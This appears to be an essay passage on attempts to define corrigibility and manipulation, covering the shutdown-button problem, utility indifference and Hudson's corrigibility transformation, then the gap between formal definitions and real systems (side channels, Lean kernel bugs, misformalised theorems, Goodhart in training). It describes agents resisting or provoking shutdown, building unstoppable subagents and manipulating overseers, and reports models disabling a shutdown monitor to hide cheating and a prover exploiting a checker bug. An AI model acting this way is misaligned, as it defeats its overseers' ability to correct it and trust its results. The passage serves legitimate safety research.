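None of these searches has produced a definition that everyone accepts, but the repairs achieved more in some than in others. The work on causation made the most orderly progress. Everyone could write the prisoner's death as a small set of equations and calculate what a definition implied about it, so people could find the clause that failed, change it and check that the new definition still gave the right answer for Suzy's throw. Flint had no comparable model of knowledge. Each of his definitions replaced the previous one. The first was too narrow, the next two were too broad, and the fourth was too narrow again.

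The antidote case also suggests checking, before any repair, whether the definition uses enough information. If two cases are identical in the information it uses but people want different answers for them, no formula based on that information alone can be right. A rock and a map can have equal mutual information with the world, so a better formula for mutual information would not have helped Flint. An agent that builds nothing and one that builds Armstrong's helper can have identical attainable scores on every goal in the list, so adjusting the penalty on those scores can't separate them. Both definitions need other information, such as what a reader can extract from the map or what the helper is doing to the world. Privacy researchers made a similar change when they moved from k-anonymity and its repairs to differential privacy.

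Adding the missing information doesn't always fix a definition. Halpern and Hitchcock's approach gives an answer only after someone says which events are normal, and people may disagree about that. A repair can also introduce a choice that is as hard as the original problem. With baselines for impact, for example, someone has to decide whether an agent should undo its own effects, which depends on whether people like those effects.

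The requirements for a measure of optimisation conflicted with each other, and *Optimisation Measures* could prove most of this because it stated them exactly. Before that, each failed measure might have seemed to need just one more adjustment. A clear purpose would help to decide which requirement to drop, and it also determines which counterexamples matter. If Flint had only wanted to predict what the robot vacuum would do in the next hour, knowledge it would never use wouldn't have mattered, and the sunken ship wouldn't have counted against his last definition. He rejected the definition because he wanted to find knowledge before a system had acted on it.

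## Corrigibility and manipulation: attempts at a definition

Alignment researchers want a definition of corrigibility partly because it could stand in for a definition of human values. If an AI system reliably accepts correction, people can fix its other faults as they find them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein et al., 2015) gives four conditions. A corrigible system tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it changes itself or builds other systems.

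Soares and colleagues wanted to remove an agent's reason to mislead its programmers, because they doubted that penalties for deception, for blocking the off switch and so on would make it corrigible. An agent that expects its programmers to change its goal still has that reason, so a penalty only makes it search for methods that the programmers' definition of deception doesn't cover.

### The shutdown button

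To make the problem small enough for mathematics, they considered an agent with a shutdown button. The programmers have a normal utility function, *N*, which may contain mistakes, and another function, *S*, which rewards shutting down. They have to combine these into one function that meets five requirements:

- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent a press.
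- It has no incentive to cause a press.
- It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it maximises *N*.

The obvious combination is to use *N* if nobody presses the button and *S* if somebody does. Suppose a robot's normal work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The robot can obstruct the button, which lowers the chance to 10%, or provoke people into pressing it, which raises the chance to 90%. Either action subtracts 1 from its utility.

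| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Obstruct it | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |
| Utility indifference | 10 | 9 | 9 |

With a reward of 0 the robot obstructs the button, and with a reward of 20 it provokes a press. A fixed reward of 10 would work here, but not if the robot's prospects later changed. Utility indifference, a technique that Soares and colleagues adapted from Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, adjusts the reward for each action *a* by adding

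*f*(*a*) = E[*N* | no press, *a*] − E[*S* | press, *a*].

The robot's expected utility is then the same whether or not someone presses the button, so it won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press.

However, this robot doesn't meet the requirement about building other agents. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery, and making the machinery obey the shutdown button would lower the robot's utility by 0.01. If the machinery keeps running after someone presses the button, *S* gives −1,000 and the correction adds 1,010, for a total of 10. Machinery that obeys the button gives 9.99, so the robot builds machinery that can't be stopped. The correction makes up for any damage the robot does to its ability to shut down, however large.

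The robot also has strange incentives to interfere with the button. Suppose *N* is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the robot just watches, the expected value is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the formula gives this plan a value of 10. The robot therefore arranges its own shutdown after bad luck. By the same reasoning, it would remove a device that pressed the button after good luck.

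Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the coin problem, but that the machinery problem was more fundamental to the method. If an agent acts exactly like a maximiser of *N* until someone presses the button, it won't give up any *N* to keep the button working. The requirements don't specify how much it should give up. "Whatever it takes" would be a bad answer, because the agent might spend vast resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

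Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) proves that indifference gives a weak form of safe shutdown if, among other things, the person remains able to judge when to stop the system, and the system and any subagents can still obey, whatever the system did earlier. The last condition assumes that the machinery problem is solved. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), indifference also led to versions of standard reinforcement learning algorithms that don't learn to prevent interruptions.

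Uncertainty about the goal is another possible source of corrigibility. In the off-switch game of 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an AI will accept shutdown if it is trying to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what that is, because the person's request is evidence that stopping is best. This requires the AI to be aiming at the person's real utility already. Soares and colleagues described an agent whose goal is the inner satisfaction of all humans, but which doesn't know what produces it. It would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

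### Definitions that give up a single utility function

Elliott Thornley proved a theorem in 2024 that poses a more general difficulty. Under six assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. The assumptions, which Thorstad (2026) sets out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, include consistent preferences, planning backwards from later choices, and caring about button tampering only for its results.

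Thorstad replies that the theorem doesn't cover an agent that people have asked to shut down. He argues that the request is evidence that carrying on would do harm, so an agent that cares about people's wishes wouldn't be indifferent to tampering after it. This is a fair limit on the theorem, but it relies on the agent caring about people's wishes, which the programmers weren't sure they had achieved. He also drops the requirement that the agent not cause the shutdown button to be pressed, since he doesn't assume it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when it would otherwise cause a catastrophe. Researchers therefore disagree about what the requirements should be as well as how to meet them.

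Thornley's proposed solution is an agent that has preferences only between runs of the same length. It has no preference between a short run and a long one, just as Maria had none between teaching and music. In 2026 Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in simple grid games to choose run lengths at random and score as high as possible at each length. They measured randomness by Shannon entropy, and usefulness by the share of the best possible score that the agent achieved at each length.

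Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run, or 10 if it first delays its shutdown. If it chooses each length equally often, it has 1 bit of entropy and collects 5.5 coins on average. If it always delays, it has no entropy and collects 10 coins. Both policies get the maximum usefulness score. Thorstad objects that the first policy's loss of performance can be arbitrarily large, since the longer run could offer any number of coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness isn't what people ordinarily mean by the word.

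*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) instead treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which a robot acts on preferences that a person communicates. One of its conditions is that preferences about shutdown and preferences about the task don't depend on each other. This seems restrictive, since people usually want to stop a machine because of what it is doing.

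Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses five utility functions with widely spaced weights. In order of priority, they reward deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having little impact (a version of Turner's measure) and doing the task. In the basic model, the assistant can bypass the switch and act, wait for the human's decision, or turn itself off. It scores +1 for deference if it waits and −1 otherwise. Nayebi proves that the best policy waits, keeps the switch working, tells the truth, minimises impact and only then pursues the task. The result about waiting follows almost directly from the deference score. Nayebi also extends the guarantee to learned scores, longer tasks and agents that create other agents.

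Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. A corrigible assistant can do harm on average, for example if the human approves harmful actions. The proof that this design benefits people assumes a vigilant human, who always chooses shutdown when it is the better option given the available information.

That information includes what the assistant tells them. An assistant counts as truthful in this model if every sentence it sends is true. Suppose it reports that a bridge passed its last three inspections but leaves out the crack it saw this morning. It still counts as truthful, but even a vigilant human may approve the wrong action.

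### A goal with nothing to protect

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) defines a goal as corrigible if the same actions are best whether or not people's attempts to change the goal through designated channels succeed. An agent with such a goal has nothing to gain from protecting it.

Hudson also shows how to turn almost any goal into a corrigible one. The agent first gets the option to refuse any update without penalty. It then receives a reward as soon as it chooses each action. The reward is the value the action would have had under the original goal if the agent had refused all updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The agent maximises only this immediate reward.

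Suppose a robot scores 10 for reaching a target and may receive a shutdown signal on the way. Accepting the signal lowers its expected score to 6, and a detour to disable the signal reduces the score by 1. The bonus is 0.1.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there, accept shutdown | 6 | 10.1 |
| Disable the signal first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
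| Disable the signal first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The best action is now to go straight to the target and accept shutdown. Hudson proves that the method works for every goal that doesn't place value on which goal the agent has. The agent performs as well as before until someone requests an update, provided that an action has essentially the same effects whichever goal the agent is pursuing. An extended version covers agents that the original agent creates, but assumes that somebody already knows which actions create incorrigible ones. Turner's impact measure needed a similar definition of a subagent, which nobody had.

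Hudson gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if it noticed the cheating. When the prompt mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt also described the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1%. The models still tried to cheat about 92% of the time, as expected, since the transformation changes how an agent responds to correction, not what it is trying to do. The experiment shows that the models could follow the description, but it doesn't test an agent that has learned such a goal through training.

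The transformation removes one motive for manipulation. The robot gets no extra reward for talking its supervisor out of an update, because its reward is calculated as if it had refused all updates. But if its original goal is to satisfy people, and changing what they want makes them easier to satisfy, the transformed goal still rewards changing what they want. A full definition of corrigibility would also have to cover this kind of influence.

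### Where counsel becomes manipulation

Soares and colleagues described one kind of manipulative action mathematically, as an action that lowers the agent's normal utility and makes a press of the shutdown button less likely. They didn't offer this as a definition. It is too broad, because an agent that takes extra trouble to make a new subagent corrigible may reassure its programmers without manipulating them. It is also too narrow, because manipulation can serve the agent's normal goal without lowering that utility.

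Researchers who test language models define manipulation in words rather than mathematically. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines it as influencing people's decisions by deliberately bypassing or weakening their capacity to reason. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) emphasises hidden influence and the exploitation of weaknesses in people's judgement. These definitions may be good enough for human raters, but a mathematical version would also have to define reasoning and weakness. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

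In May 2026, Steven Byrnes's *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* treated the difficulty of defining manipulation as central to the search for a true name. An AI can avoid shutdown by disabling the button or by persuading someone not to want to press it, and most people would call both incorrigible. But friends, teachers and books also change what people want, often for the better. People's long-term goals are partly undecided, so we can't define manipulation as moving someone away from what they really want. Byrnes knows of no principled line between manipulation and good counsel.

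He needs one because he works on the safety of AI with motivations loosely modelled on those of the human brain. Such an AI would want people to feel good and would also respect their preferences and norms. He worries that the desire for people to feel good would eventually override that respect. The AI might shift norms gradually, without breaking any of them at any step, until people accepted a future of drugged bliss.

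### Proposals and replies

In 2024, Max Harms suggested comparing what a person wants with what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. He offered this as a stopgap that would penalise good and bad changes alike. Byrnes objected that even a plain fact can change what someone wants. Harms replied that he meant terminal values, the things people want for their own sake. The AI could tell someone that a shop is closed, but shouldn't tell them intense stories about the suffering of pigs that change how much they care about pigs. Byrnes then noted in his post that he might have overstated his objection. He still doesn't know how to train a brain-like system to respect the distinction, and Harms agrees that the stopgap is bad.

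One could instead judge the AI by what the person would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but asks whether such reflection has a single result and whether an AI that pursued that result would accept correction now. He also has no idea how to train a system to pursue it.

A reader described a related proposal from the 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu. Roughly, the AI takes an action only if the person's future selves approve of it overall, including the selves who would exist if the AI had acted differently. A super-persuasive advertisement for paperclips fails this test, because the selves who never saw it hate the result. But suppose the AI can choose whether to give someone an experience that would move them one unit towards valuing cats over dogs. If the two resulting selves have equal weight, the person probably ends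 up moving by half a unit. The result depends on the weights, which someone still has to choose.

Jacob Cannell proposed in 2022 that AI should maximise people's empowerment, roughly their ability to achieve whatever they might want. We could measure empowerment in bits, so that someone who can bring about any of eight outcomes has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. They still have 3 bits if an AI manipulates them into choosing a different outcome, so this measure can't detect manipulation.

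Byrnes thought Cannell hoped that an AI would learn to protect itself from manipulation and then extend the idea to people. He doubted this would work, because an AI that wants paperclips protects its goal simply because changing it would lead to fewer paperclips, whereas people are still working out what they want. Cannell replied that this wasn't quite his view, and that self-empowerment alone would produce a dangerous AI. He also agreed that empowerment is "not the absence of being manipulated", and that manipulating people might sometimes be the best way to increase their long-term potential. He thinks every approach to alignment faces this trade-off.

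Under Abram Demski's 2022 definition of Vingean agency, something is an agent if an observer can predict the outcome it will achieve better than the actions it will take. A chess novice, for example, may expect a grandmaster to win without being able to predict the moves. But a person whom an AI has brainwashed into wanting paperclips still counts as an agent if they carry out a clever plan to make paperclips. Byrnes concludes that the definition identifies agents but doesn't protect their desires.

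Demski answered with an account of legitimate changes of mind. People usually trust their future opinions because they expect to have learned more, but not if they expect to be drunk or deceived. Many people refuse heroin even though they know that taking it would make them want more, because they don't consider that change legitimate. The idea of an illegitimate change describes what an AI should avoid more clearly than "manipulation" does, but Demski acknowledges that the difference is mainly in terminology. He expects a full account of legitimacy to be as complex as human values.

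An AI could also inform people without steering them towards any particular conclusion. Flint's definition of optimisation might help detect such steering. Byrnes finds this approach close to ordinary intuition, but he wants AI to explain new and difficult ideas about AI safety. He doubts that it could do so without caring whether people understand, because it would have to notice confusion and plan how to correct it. Since people's beliefs affect their desires, the AI would be steering those too.

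One reader suggested that the AI should aim for people to understand the evidence and arguments fully, without trying to influence their conclusion. This seems the strongest reply, because good teachers often do something similar. The proposal still needs a definition of understanding that an AI couldn't satisfy by making one conclusion feel obvious. Another reader pointed out that a well-meaning believer in a false religion or conspiracy theory also thinks they are helping people understand.

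Limits on impact don't separate good advice from brainwashing, because both can change a person's goals and have large effects. Byrnes also considers letting the AI learn which kinds of influence people approve of. He regards this as giving up on finding a true name, and fears that an AI could gradually change what people approve of too.

### The free-will diagnosis

Byrnes offers an explanation for these failures. When people can't predict someone's actions but can see what they are trying to achieve, they imagine a self inside the person that wants things and is the uncaused source of those actions. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the action back to Bob's will and say Bob manipulated Ahmed. If Ahmed knew what the button did, they trace it only to Ahmed's own will.

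A better model of Ahmed includes the causes of his decision in his hormones, upbringing and conversations, and a sufficiently capable AI could predict how each would affect him. In its model, all the AI's options influence Ahmed, and none leaves his choice to an uncaused self. Byrnes therefore expects the idea of manipulation to become less coherent as the AI's understanding of people improves.

Byrnes considers the objection that people are often helpful despite using the same mistaken picture. The moon seems to follow a person walking at night, but they can still calculate lunar trajectories at NASA because they use a different model there. An AI might likewise plan with an accurate model of people in which "manipulation" plays no part. People who get good at influencing others also tend to call it inspiration or leadership. Byrnes guesses that empowerment, agency, manipulation, corrigibility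 and several related concepts have no true names, or at least none useful for alignment.

Some readers thought Byrnes was discarding too much. One defined deception without mentioning free will: an AI says something false or incomplete, and a person forms a false belief as a result and acts in a way that serves the AI's preferences instead of their own. Byrnes answered that he meant his account of free will only to show that a true name might not exist, and that his main argument was his review of the proposals. His conclusion doesn't depend entirely on that account, but a review of failed proposals can't rule out one that nobody has thought of. The reader's definition covers a clear case, though not an AI that changes what someone wants by telling them only true things.

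### Wentworth's argument from problem solving

In a comment on the post, Wentworth gave a reason to think that some form of corrigibility has a true name. He thinks general intelligence probably works by dividing a problem into subproblems and passing each to another copy of the same general problem solver. A copy working on one subproblem could often do better by taking over a copy working on another. If the copies did this all the time, the system could never solve a complicated problem, so any general intelligence of this kind must have some way to stop them from overriding or manipulating one another. Wentworth speculated that there may be a natural way to do this, which different systems would tend to find.

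Byrnes replied with the example of someone who wants to look nice tonight and has ten minutes to dry a wet sweater. The hottest dryer setting would shrink it. The part of the mind that is drying the sweater doesn't solve this by deleting the wish to look nice, because no part is that separate from the rest. People focus on one piece of a plan at a time, as they look at one area of a large painting, while the other pieces stay in the background and influence what they do.

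Wentworth said the example missed his point, because deleting the wish wouldn't help to dry the sweater. The danger is that drying it takes attention the person needs for looking nice. People often get absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Byrnes agreed, but said that people later notice the failure and learn from it. He concluded that an AI should keep its supervisor's wishes in mind and learn from any violations, which many people already treat as the default plan.

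One reader objected that human brains mostly work on one subgoal at a time and don't pass subgoals to separate parts. Another replied that even then, something must keep a person's present planning compatible with their other goals. Someone who needs to buy food might tie a string around their finger as a reminder, but they don't consider making themselves vomit so that they will be hungrier and buy more. A third reader suggested giving each part a restricted version of its problem. For example, a route planner can choose to turn left at the lights, but its list of actions doesn't include brainwashing the person who wants the route.

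If Wentworth's premise is right, his argument shows that goal-directed parts have at least one workable way to leave one another's goals mostly alone, but it doesn't show that this would work between an AI and a person. Inside a single problem solver, a change to a subgoal can be judged by whether it helps solve the larger problem. If the shop is closed, switching from "drive to the shop" to "order a meal" is a good change because it still gets the person fed. A person whose long-term goals are undecided may have no larger goal that could settle whether an AI's influence was good, which is the difficulty Byrnes started with. Wentworth called the argument "frustratingly non-constructive", since it gives a reason to look for a definition but doesn't supply one.

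## Carrying the definition into a real system

Corrigibility still has no agreed definition. Secrecy, privacy and mathematical proof have good ones, yet systems that rely on them sometimes fail. Engineers may be unable to measure what they have defined, leave part of a device out of their model, or write software that doesn't match the mathematics. If they train an AI system on the definition, it may learn to pursue something else.

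### Estimating zero from samples

A reader of *Why Agent Foundations?* objected that nobody can confirm that two signals have zero mutual information. Suppose someone tosses two independent fair coins three times each, and both land heads, heads, tails. Each coin's results predict the other's perfectly in this sample, so the estimated mutual information is 0.918 bits, the full uncertainty about a coin that lands heads two times in three, even though the true value is 0.

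With coins, more tosses solve most of the problem, and after 1,000 tosses of each the estimate averages about 0.0007 bits. The problem is much harder to solve with keys. Suppose an engineer records 1,000 radio signals from a device that uses a new 256-bit key each time. No key appears twice, and if the recordings are detailed enough, no signal does either. Each signal is paired with exactly one key in the sample, so the estimate is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, whether the device is broadcasting its keys or only noise.

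Wentworth answered that engineers don't need a general method for computing mutual information, just as programmers can avoid infinite loops without a general method for deciding whether a program halts. They can choose a design that lets them prove what they need. The reader replied that programmers can read their programs, but people know a physical device only through a finite number of observations. Another reader thought this contrast was too sharp, because engineers know how their hardware works, though not perfectly. They take "zero" to mean within a tolerance of zero, and a thick enough lead wall can make the signal as weak as they need.

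Shannon's formula for a noisy channel shows how such an argument could work. Suppose that outside the wall, normally distributed background noise is a million times as powerful as the signal. One measurement then carries at most ½ log₂(1 + 10⁻⁶) bits, or about 0.0000007. The engineer can calculate this from the properties of the wall and the noise, without comparing keys with signals. But the tolerance has to cover everything the attacker may record, because ten million measurements of a device that keeps using the same key could reveal up to about 7 bits.

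This seems a good answer to the objection about sampling, but it moves the uncertainty into the engineer's model of the device. The reader who proposed the wall relied on it only where there is no intelligent and resourceful adversary to look for a way around it.

### Channels outside the model

Attackers have often found such ways. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could work out a device's private key by precisely timing its calculations, even if nobody knew how to break the cipher mathematically.

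Some public-key systems decrypt a message by raising a number *c* to a secret power. A common method goes through the binary digits of the power from left to right. It squares the running result for each digit, and if the digit is 1, it also multiplies by *c*. For the power 11, which is 1011 in binary, a device squares and multiplies for the first digit, only squares for the second, and squares and multiplies for each of the last two. The total time depends on how many digits are 1. If squaring and multiplying use different amounts of electricity, anyone who can tell them apart in a record of the device's electricity use can read off 1011.

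The cipher's security proof is still correct, because it concerns an attacker who sees only the ciphertext and the public key. The engineers left timing and power use out of the leak *L*, just as the earlier radio example left out the electricity meter. Somebody had to notice that a calculation takes time and uses power, and better mathematics about ciphertexts would not have shown them that.

Once they know about the channel, they can extend the model to include it and look for a design that is secure in the larger model. For example, the device can multiply by *c* for every digit and discard the result when the digit is 0. But a compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, may remove the extra multiplication because its result is never used, leaving the running program insecure even though the design is secure.

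### Noise that a computer cannot produce

The textbook method for achieving differential privacy adds Laplace noise, which can take any real value, but a computer stores it as a floating-point number, rounded to a limited number of digits. In 2012 Ilya Mironov showed that this rounding could break the privacy guarantee.

Suppose a crude computer can produce only the noise values 0, ±0.7 and ±1.6. If the true count of drug users is 3, it may publish 3.7. If the count is 4, it can never publish 3.7, because that would require noise of −0.3. Someone who sees 3.7 and knows that the count is either 3 or 4 can be certain that it is 3. The definition limits the ratio between the probabilities of publishing 3.7 under the two counts to e^ε, but here one of them is zero, so no value of ε is large enough. Real floating-point numbers are much closer together, but they also have gaps, and these fall in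 different places for different counts.

The proof assumed noise that the computer couldn't generate. One remedy is to add only whole numbers, with the probability of *k* proportional to e^(−ε|*k*|), and to generate them with exact arithmetic. Either count can then produce any whole number, and the ratio stays within e^ε. Programmers can still make mistakes implementing this, so some have proved their programs correct. Lean (2026), the project behind a widely used program for checking proofs, describes one such system, SampCert, as the first comprehensive machine-checked foundation of its kind.

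### Bugs in the proof checker

Proof has one of the best definitions people have found. A formal proof is a finite series of steps, each permitted by stated rules, and checking one requires no insight. However long an AI system searches for a proof, it can't make an invalid step valid, so the definition should survive any amount of optimisation. Programs such as Lean apply the definition using a core called the kernel, which checks every step. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that people can trust a proof verified by Lean only as far as they trust the kernel. A soundness bug in the kernel allows someone to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

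In the summer of 2026, people found a series of soundness bugs, mostly with the help of AI models. On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed one that Patrick Hulin had discovered with GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks were already possible. Four others were more serious, and the table compares their effects on Lean's kernel and on nanoda, an independently written checker.

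| Fixed in Lean | What was wrong | Effect on nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | The kernel skipped a check on some recursively defined types | It lacked this bug, but an older version had another one |
| 21 August | Whether the kernel treated two expressions as equal could depend on earlier comparisons | It rejected both known exploits |
| 21 August | The kernel failed to reject some malformed expressions | It accepted the false proof too |
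| 21 August | A counter in the software beneath the kernel could overflow | It doesn't use that software |

Ramana Kumar found the first bug in the table, which allowed a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, or tripled and increased by 1 when odd. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* reports that the false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda by exploiting an unrelated bug there. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the three August bugs with the company's internal models and reported them. According to Lean, all three require deliberately constructed input, so they matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources.

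A fault outside the kernel can have the same effect. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct because of a fault in a function that extracts pieces of text. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a tester attacked a data-compression program that its developers had proved correct, and found a memory error in the software the program ran on.

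*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) concludes from the kernel bugs that machine-checked proof leads to an infinite regress. To trust a proof, someone must trust the kernel, then the compiler that built it, then the operating system. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) acknowledges a gap but suggests narrowing it by rechecking proofs with an independent program, proving the kernel correct in another theory, or keeping the kernel small enough to read. None of these gives certainty, and the malformed expressions show that separately written checkers can share a mistake. But it is harder for an attacker to get an invalid proof past several checkers than past Lean's kernel alone.

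It is unclear how long experts would take to spot a false proof. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two specialists bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof will pass Lean's recommended test for untrusted proofs and then survive at least 48 hours of discussion by experienced users. Max, who bets that one will, expects AI systems to learn to cheat when developers train them against the checker. His opponent, Thomas, also expects more soundness bugs but thinks exploits are brittle. For example, writing out the faulty part of the Collatz proof as ordinary source code produces an error before it reaches the kernel.

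In each of these cases the software accepted something that the rules forbid, so the bugs don't show that the definition of proof is wrong. Inconsistent rules would be a much deeper problem, because even a perfect kernel would then accept false theorems. Lean's rules are partly defined by whatever its kernel accepts, so people may be unable to decide whether a strange result comes from a bug or from a badly chosen rule. Thomas would like the rules to have a complete mathematical description instead.

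### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Even a perfect checker establishes only the formal statement someone gave it, and people often write statements that don't match what they meant. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a* does not hold for all natural numbers. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 3, the left side is 3.

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) looked for such mistakes in five collections of problems that researchers use to test AI systems, and in modified copies of those collections. Their programs flagged 4,833 possible defects in about 10,000 problems and proved that 398 of them were real. Some statements had counterexamples, and others had assumptions that contradicted one another, so any conclusion followed. These numbers are not error rates, because the same problem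 may appear in several copies.

Careful experts make these mistakes too. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months writing the main theorems of 50 recent papers in Lean by hand, and reviewed every statement. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In another 7, they found that the published theorem was false as written, usually because it omitted a trivial assumption. In one theorem, the upper limit on a probability is proportional to the logarithm of a certain size. If the size is 1, its logarithm is 0, so the theorem implies that a positive number is no greater than 0. The mathematicians who wrote it meant sizes of at least 2.

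For unsolved problems, there is no known proof to compare with the statement. Browning and colleagues report that one collection, Formal Conjectures, had 3,604 formalised statements by 2 October 2026 and had accepted 511 corrections to faulty ones. Some statements may have needed more than one correction. The collection's own paper, *Formal Conjectures* (2026), reports 291 corrected mistakes, apparently because it counts them differently. AI systems regularly try to prove or disprove everything in the collection, and when people inspect the results, they mainly find errors in the statements.

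*h1* (2026) describes a conjecture about smooth four-dimensional shapes that resemble a sphere, whose Lean version left out the requirement that any two different points have separate surroundings. Mathematicians usually assume this requirement without mentioning it. Someone then refuted the Lean version with a shape that lacks this property, but the refutation has no bearing on the real conjecture. In 2025, an AI system called Aristotle proved a formal version of a problem posed by Paul Erdős. Boris Alexeev, who had run the system, agreed that it had solved "a" version of the problem and that the version in a 1996 paper was still open.

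AI models can also miss these mistakes. *AI4SLT* (2026) reports three wrongly stated goals that survived several rounds of checking by an AI agent. The agent kept failing to complete the proofs and suggested larger and larger changes to them, until people constructed counterexamples showing that the goals were false. In each of these cases, the definition of proof worked as intended. The failures came from the concepts in the theorem, which need accurate definitions of their own.

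### Training on the definition

An AI system trained on the right definition may still not pursue it, even if developers can measure it well enough and have implemented it without bugs. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (October 2025) uses "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" for the belief that training produces a model that does as well as possible on its objective, and argues that this belief is almost always false.

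The paper divides a trained model's shortfall into three parts. Suppose the lowest loss any model could achieve on real-world cases is 0.10, and the best network of the chosen size would achieve 0.12. The 0.02 difference is approximation error. If the network that best fits the training data has a real-world loss of 0.20, the additional 0.08 is estimation error. The remaining part, optimisation error, comes from training that doesn't find this network.

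*Take Goodhart Seriously* treats all three parts as at least zero, but the last can be negative. If developers stop training early, the model may fit the oddities of the training data less closely and reach a loss of 0.15, which makes the optimisation error −0.05. The total shortfall, here 0.05, still can't be negative, and it would be zero only by extraordinary luck, so the paper is right that the assumption is false in practice. This alone is no reason for alarm, since a model that falls slightly short in every situation does little harm.

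The estimation error is more worrying, because the training data may fit more than one goal, just as labelled smiles fit more than one concept. *Take Goodhart Seriously* mentions image models that associate insects with foliage. If every insect in the training pictures is on a leaf and no other picture contains a leaf, a model that detects leaves does as well in training as one that detects insects. A better definition of "insect" wouldn't help, and an agent trained on a true name for human values could learn the wrong goal in the same way.

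*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues from these gaps that continued optimisation will plausibly make advanced systems worse by their developers' standards, and that optimisation should therefore be capped. This step is much weaker. It relies on theorems about heavy-tailed errors, which the paper acknowledges hold only for particular distributions. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, a lighter tail made the outcome worse, so comparing tails isn't always enough. The paper is right that developers can't observe the relevant distribution, but their ignorance doesn't make the worst case the most likely one. The paper expects large errors because an objective leaves many things people care about unconstrained. If the objective were a true name, only gaps in the training would leave those things unconstrained, and the theorems don't show how the resulting errors are distributed.

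The argument also combines two kinds of optimisation. Training for longer selects more strongly among models, and with varied examples it can bring the learned goal closer to the intended one. A trained agent that searches harder selects more strongly among actions, which makes any remaining difference between the two goals more harmful. The theorems don't determine which effect will be larger. A badly trained model may also have no goal at all and just make mistakes, as the insect detector does.

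Proof-writing systems are a useful test case because their developers can reward them whenever a checker accepts a proof. Such a system may learn to prove theorems or merely to get proofs past the checker, and both earn the same reward unless the checker has a bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs from the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on a bug in older versions of Lean that let a command report success without a complete proof. These three proofs show that the system's output could exploit the gap between proving a theorem and passing the checker, though they don't show what the system had learned to pursue.

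People can deal with this problem without knowing what goal the system has learned. They can run a corrected checker on every proof, and it will reject the bad ones. The definition then constrains the output as well as serving as a training target. This works for proofs because people can check them before relying on them. An agent's actions are much harder to check against a definition of human values, because many of their effects appear only after the agent has acted.

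### What the definition still provides

One reader who accepted much of the criticism of the radio example distinguished two ways the engineers could fail. They may overlook an interaction, such as a vibration that depends on the key, or they may know about an interaction but overlook a way to exploit it. Zero mutual information rules out the second kind of failure but not the first. The engineers can still use the definition to look for interactions they missed. If they change a circuit to make it faster, they can ask whether its timing now depends on the secret.

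A proof's stated assumptions also help people find the cause of a failure. After Kocher's attack, cryptographers could trace the failure directly to the assumption that an attacker sees only the ciphertext, and didn't have to doubt the mathematics of their ciphers.

*Keel* (2026) shows how precisely developers can list their assumptions. Keel is a program that checks safety certificates for small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The proofs about its checking method depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proofs that connect this method to a formal model of C code use two more, about external functions and inline assembly. If Keel accepted a bad certificate, its developers could examine these axioms, then Lean, the compiler and the wording of the theorems.

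This helps only if somebody notices the failure in time. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture attracts experts immediately, and they can withdraw it once they find the bug. An agent that has learned the wrong goal may show no sign of the problem until it is too late.

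## Judging whether a concept has such a definition at all

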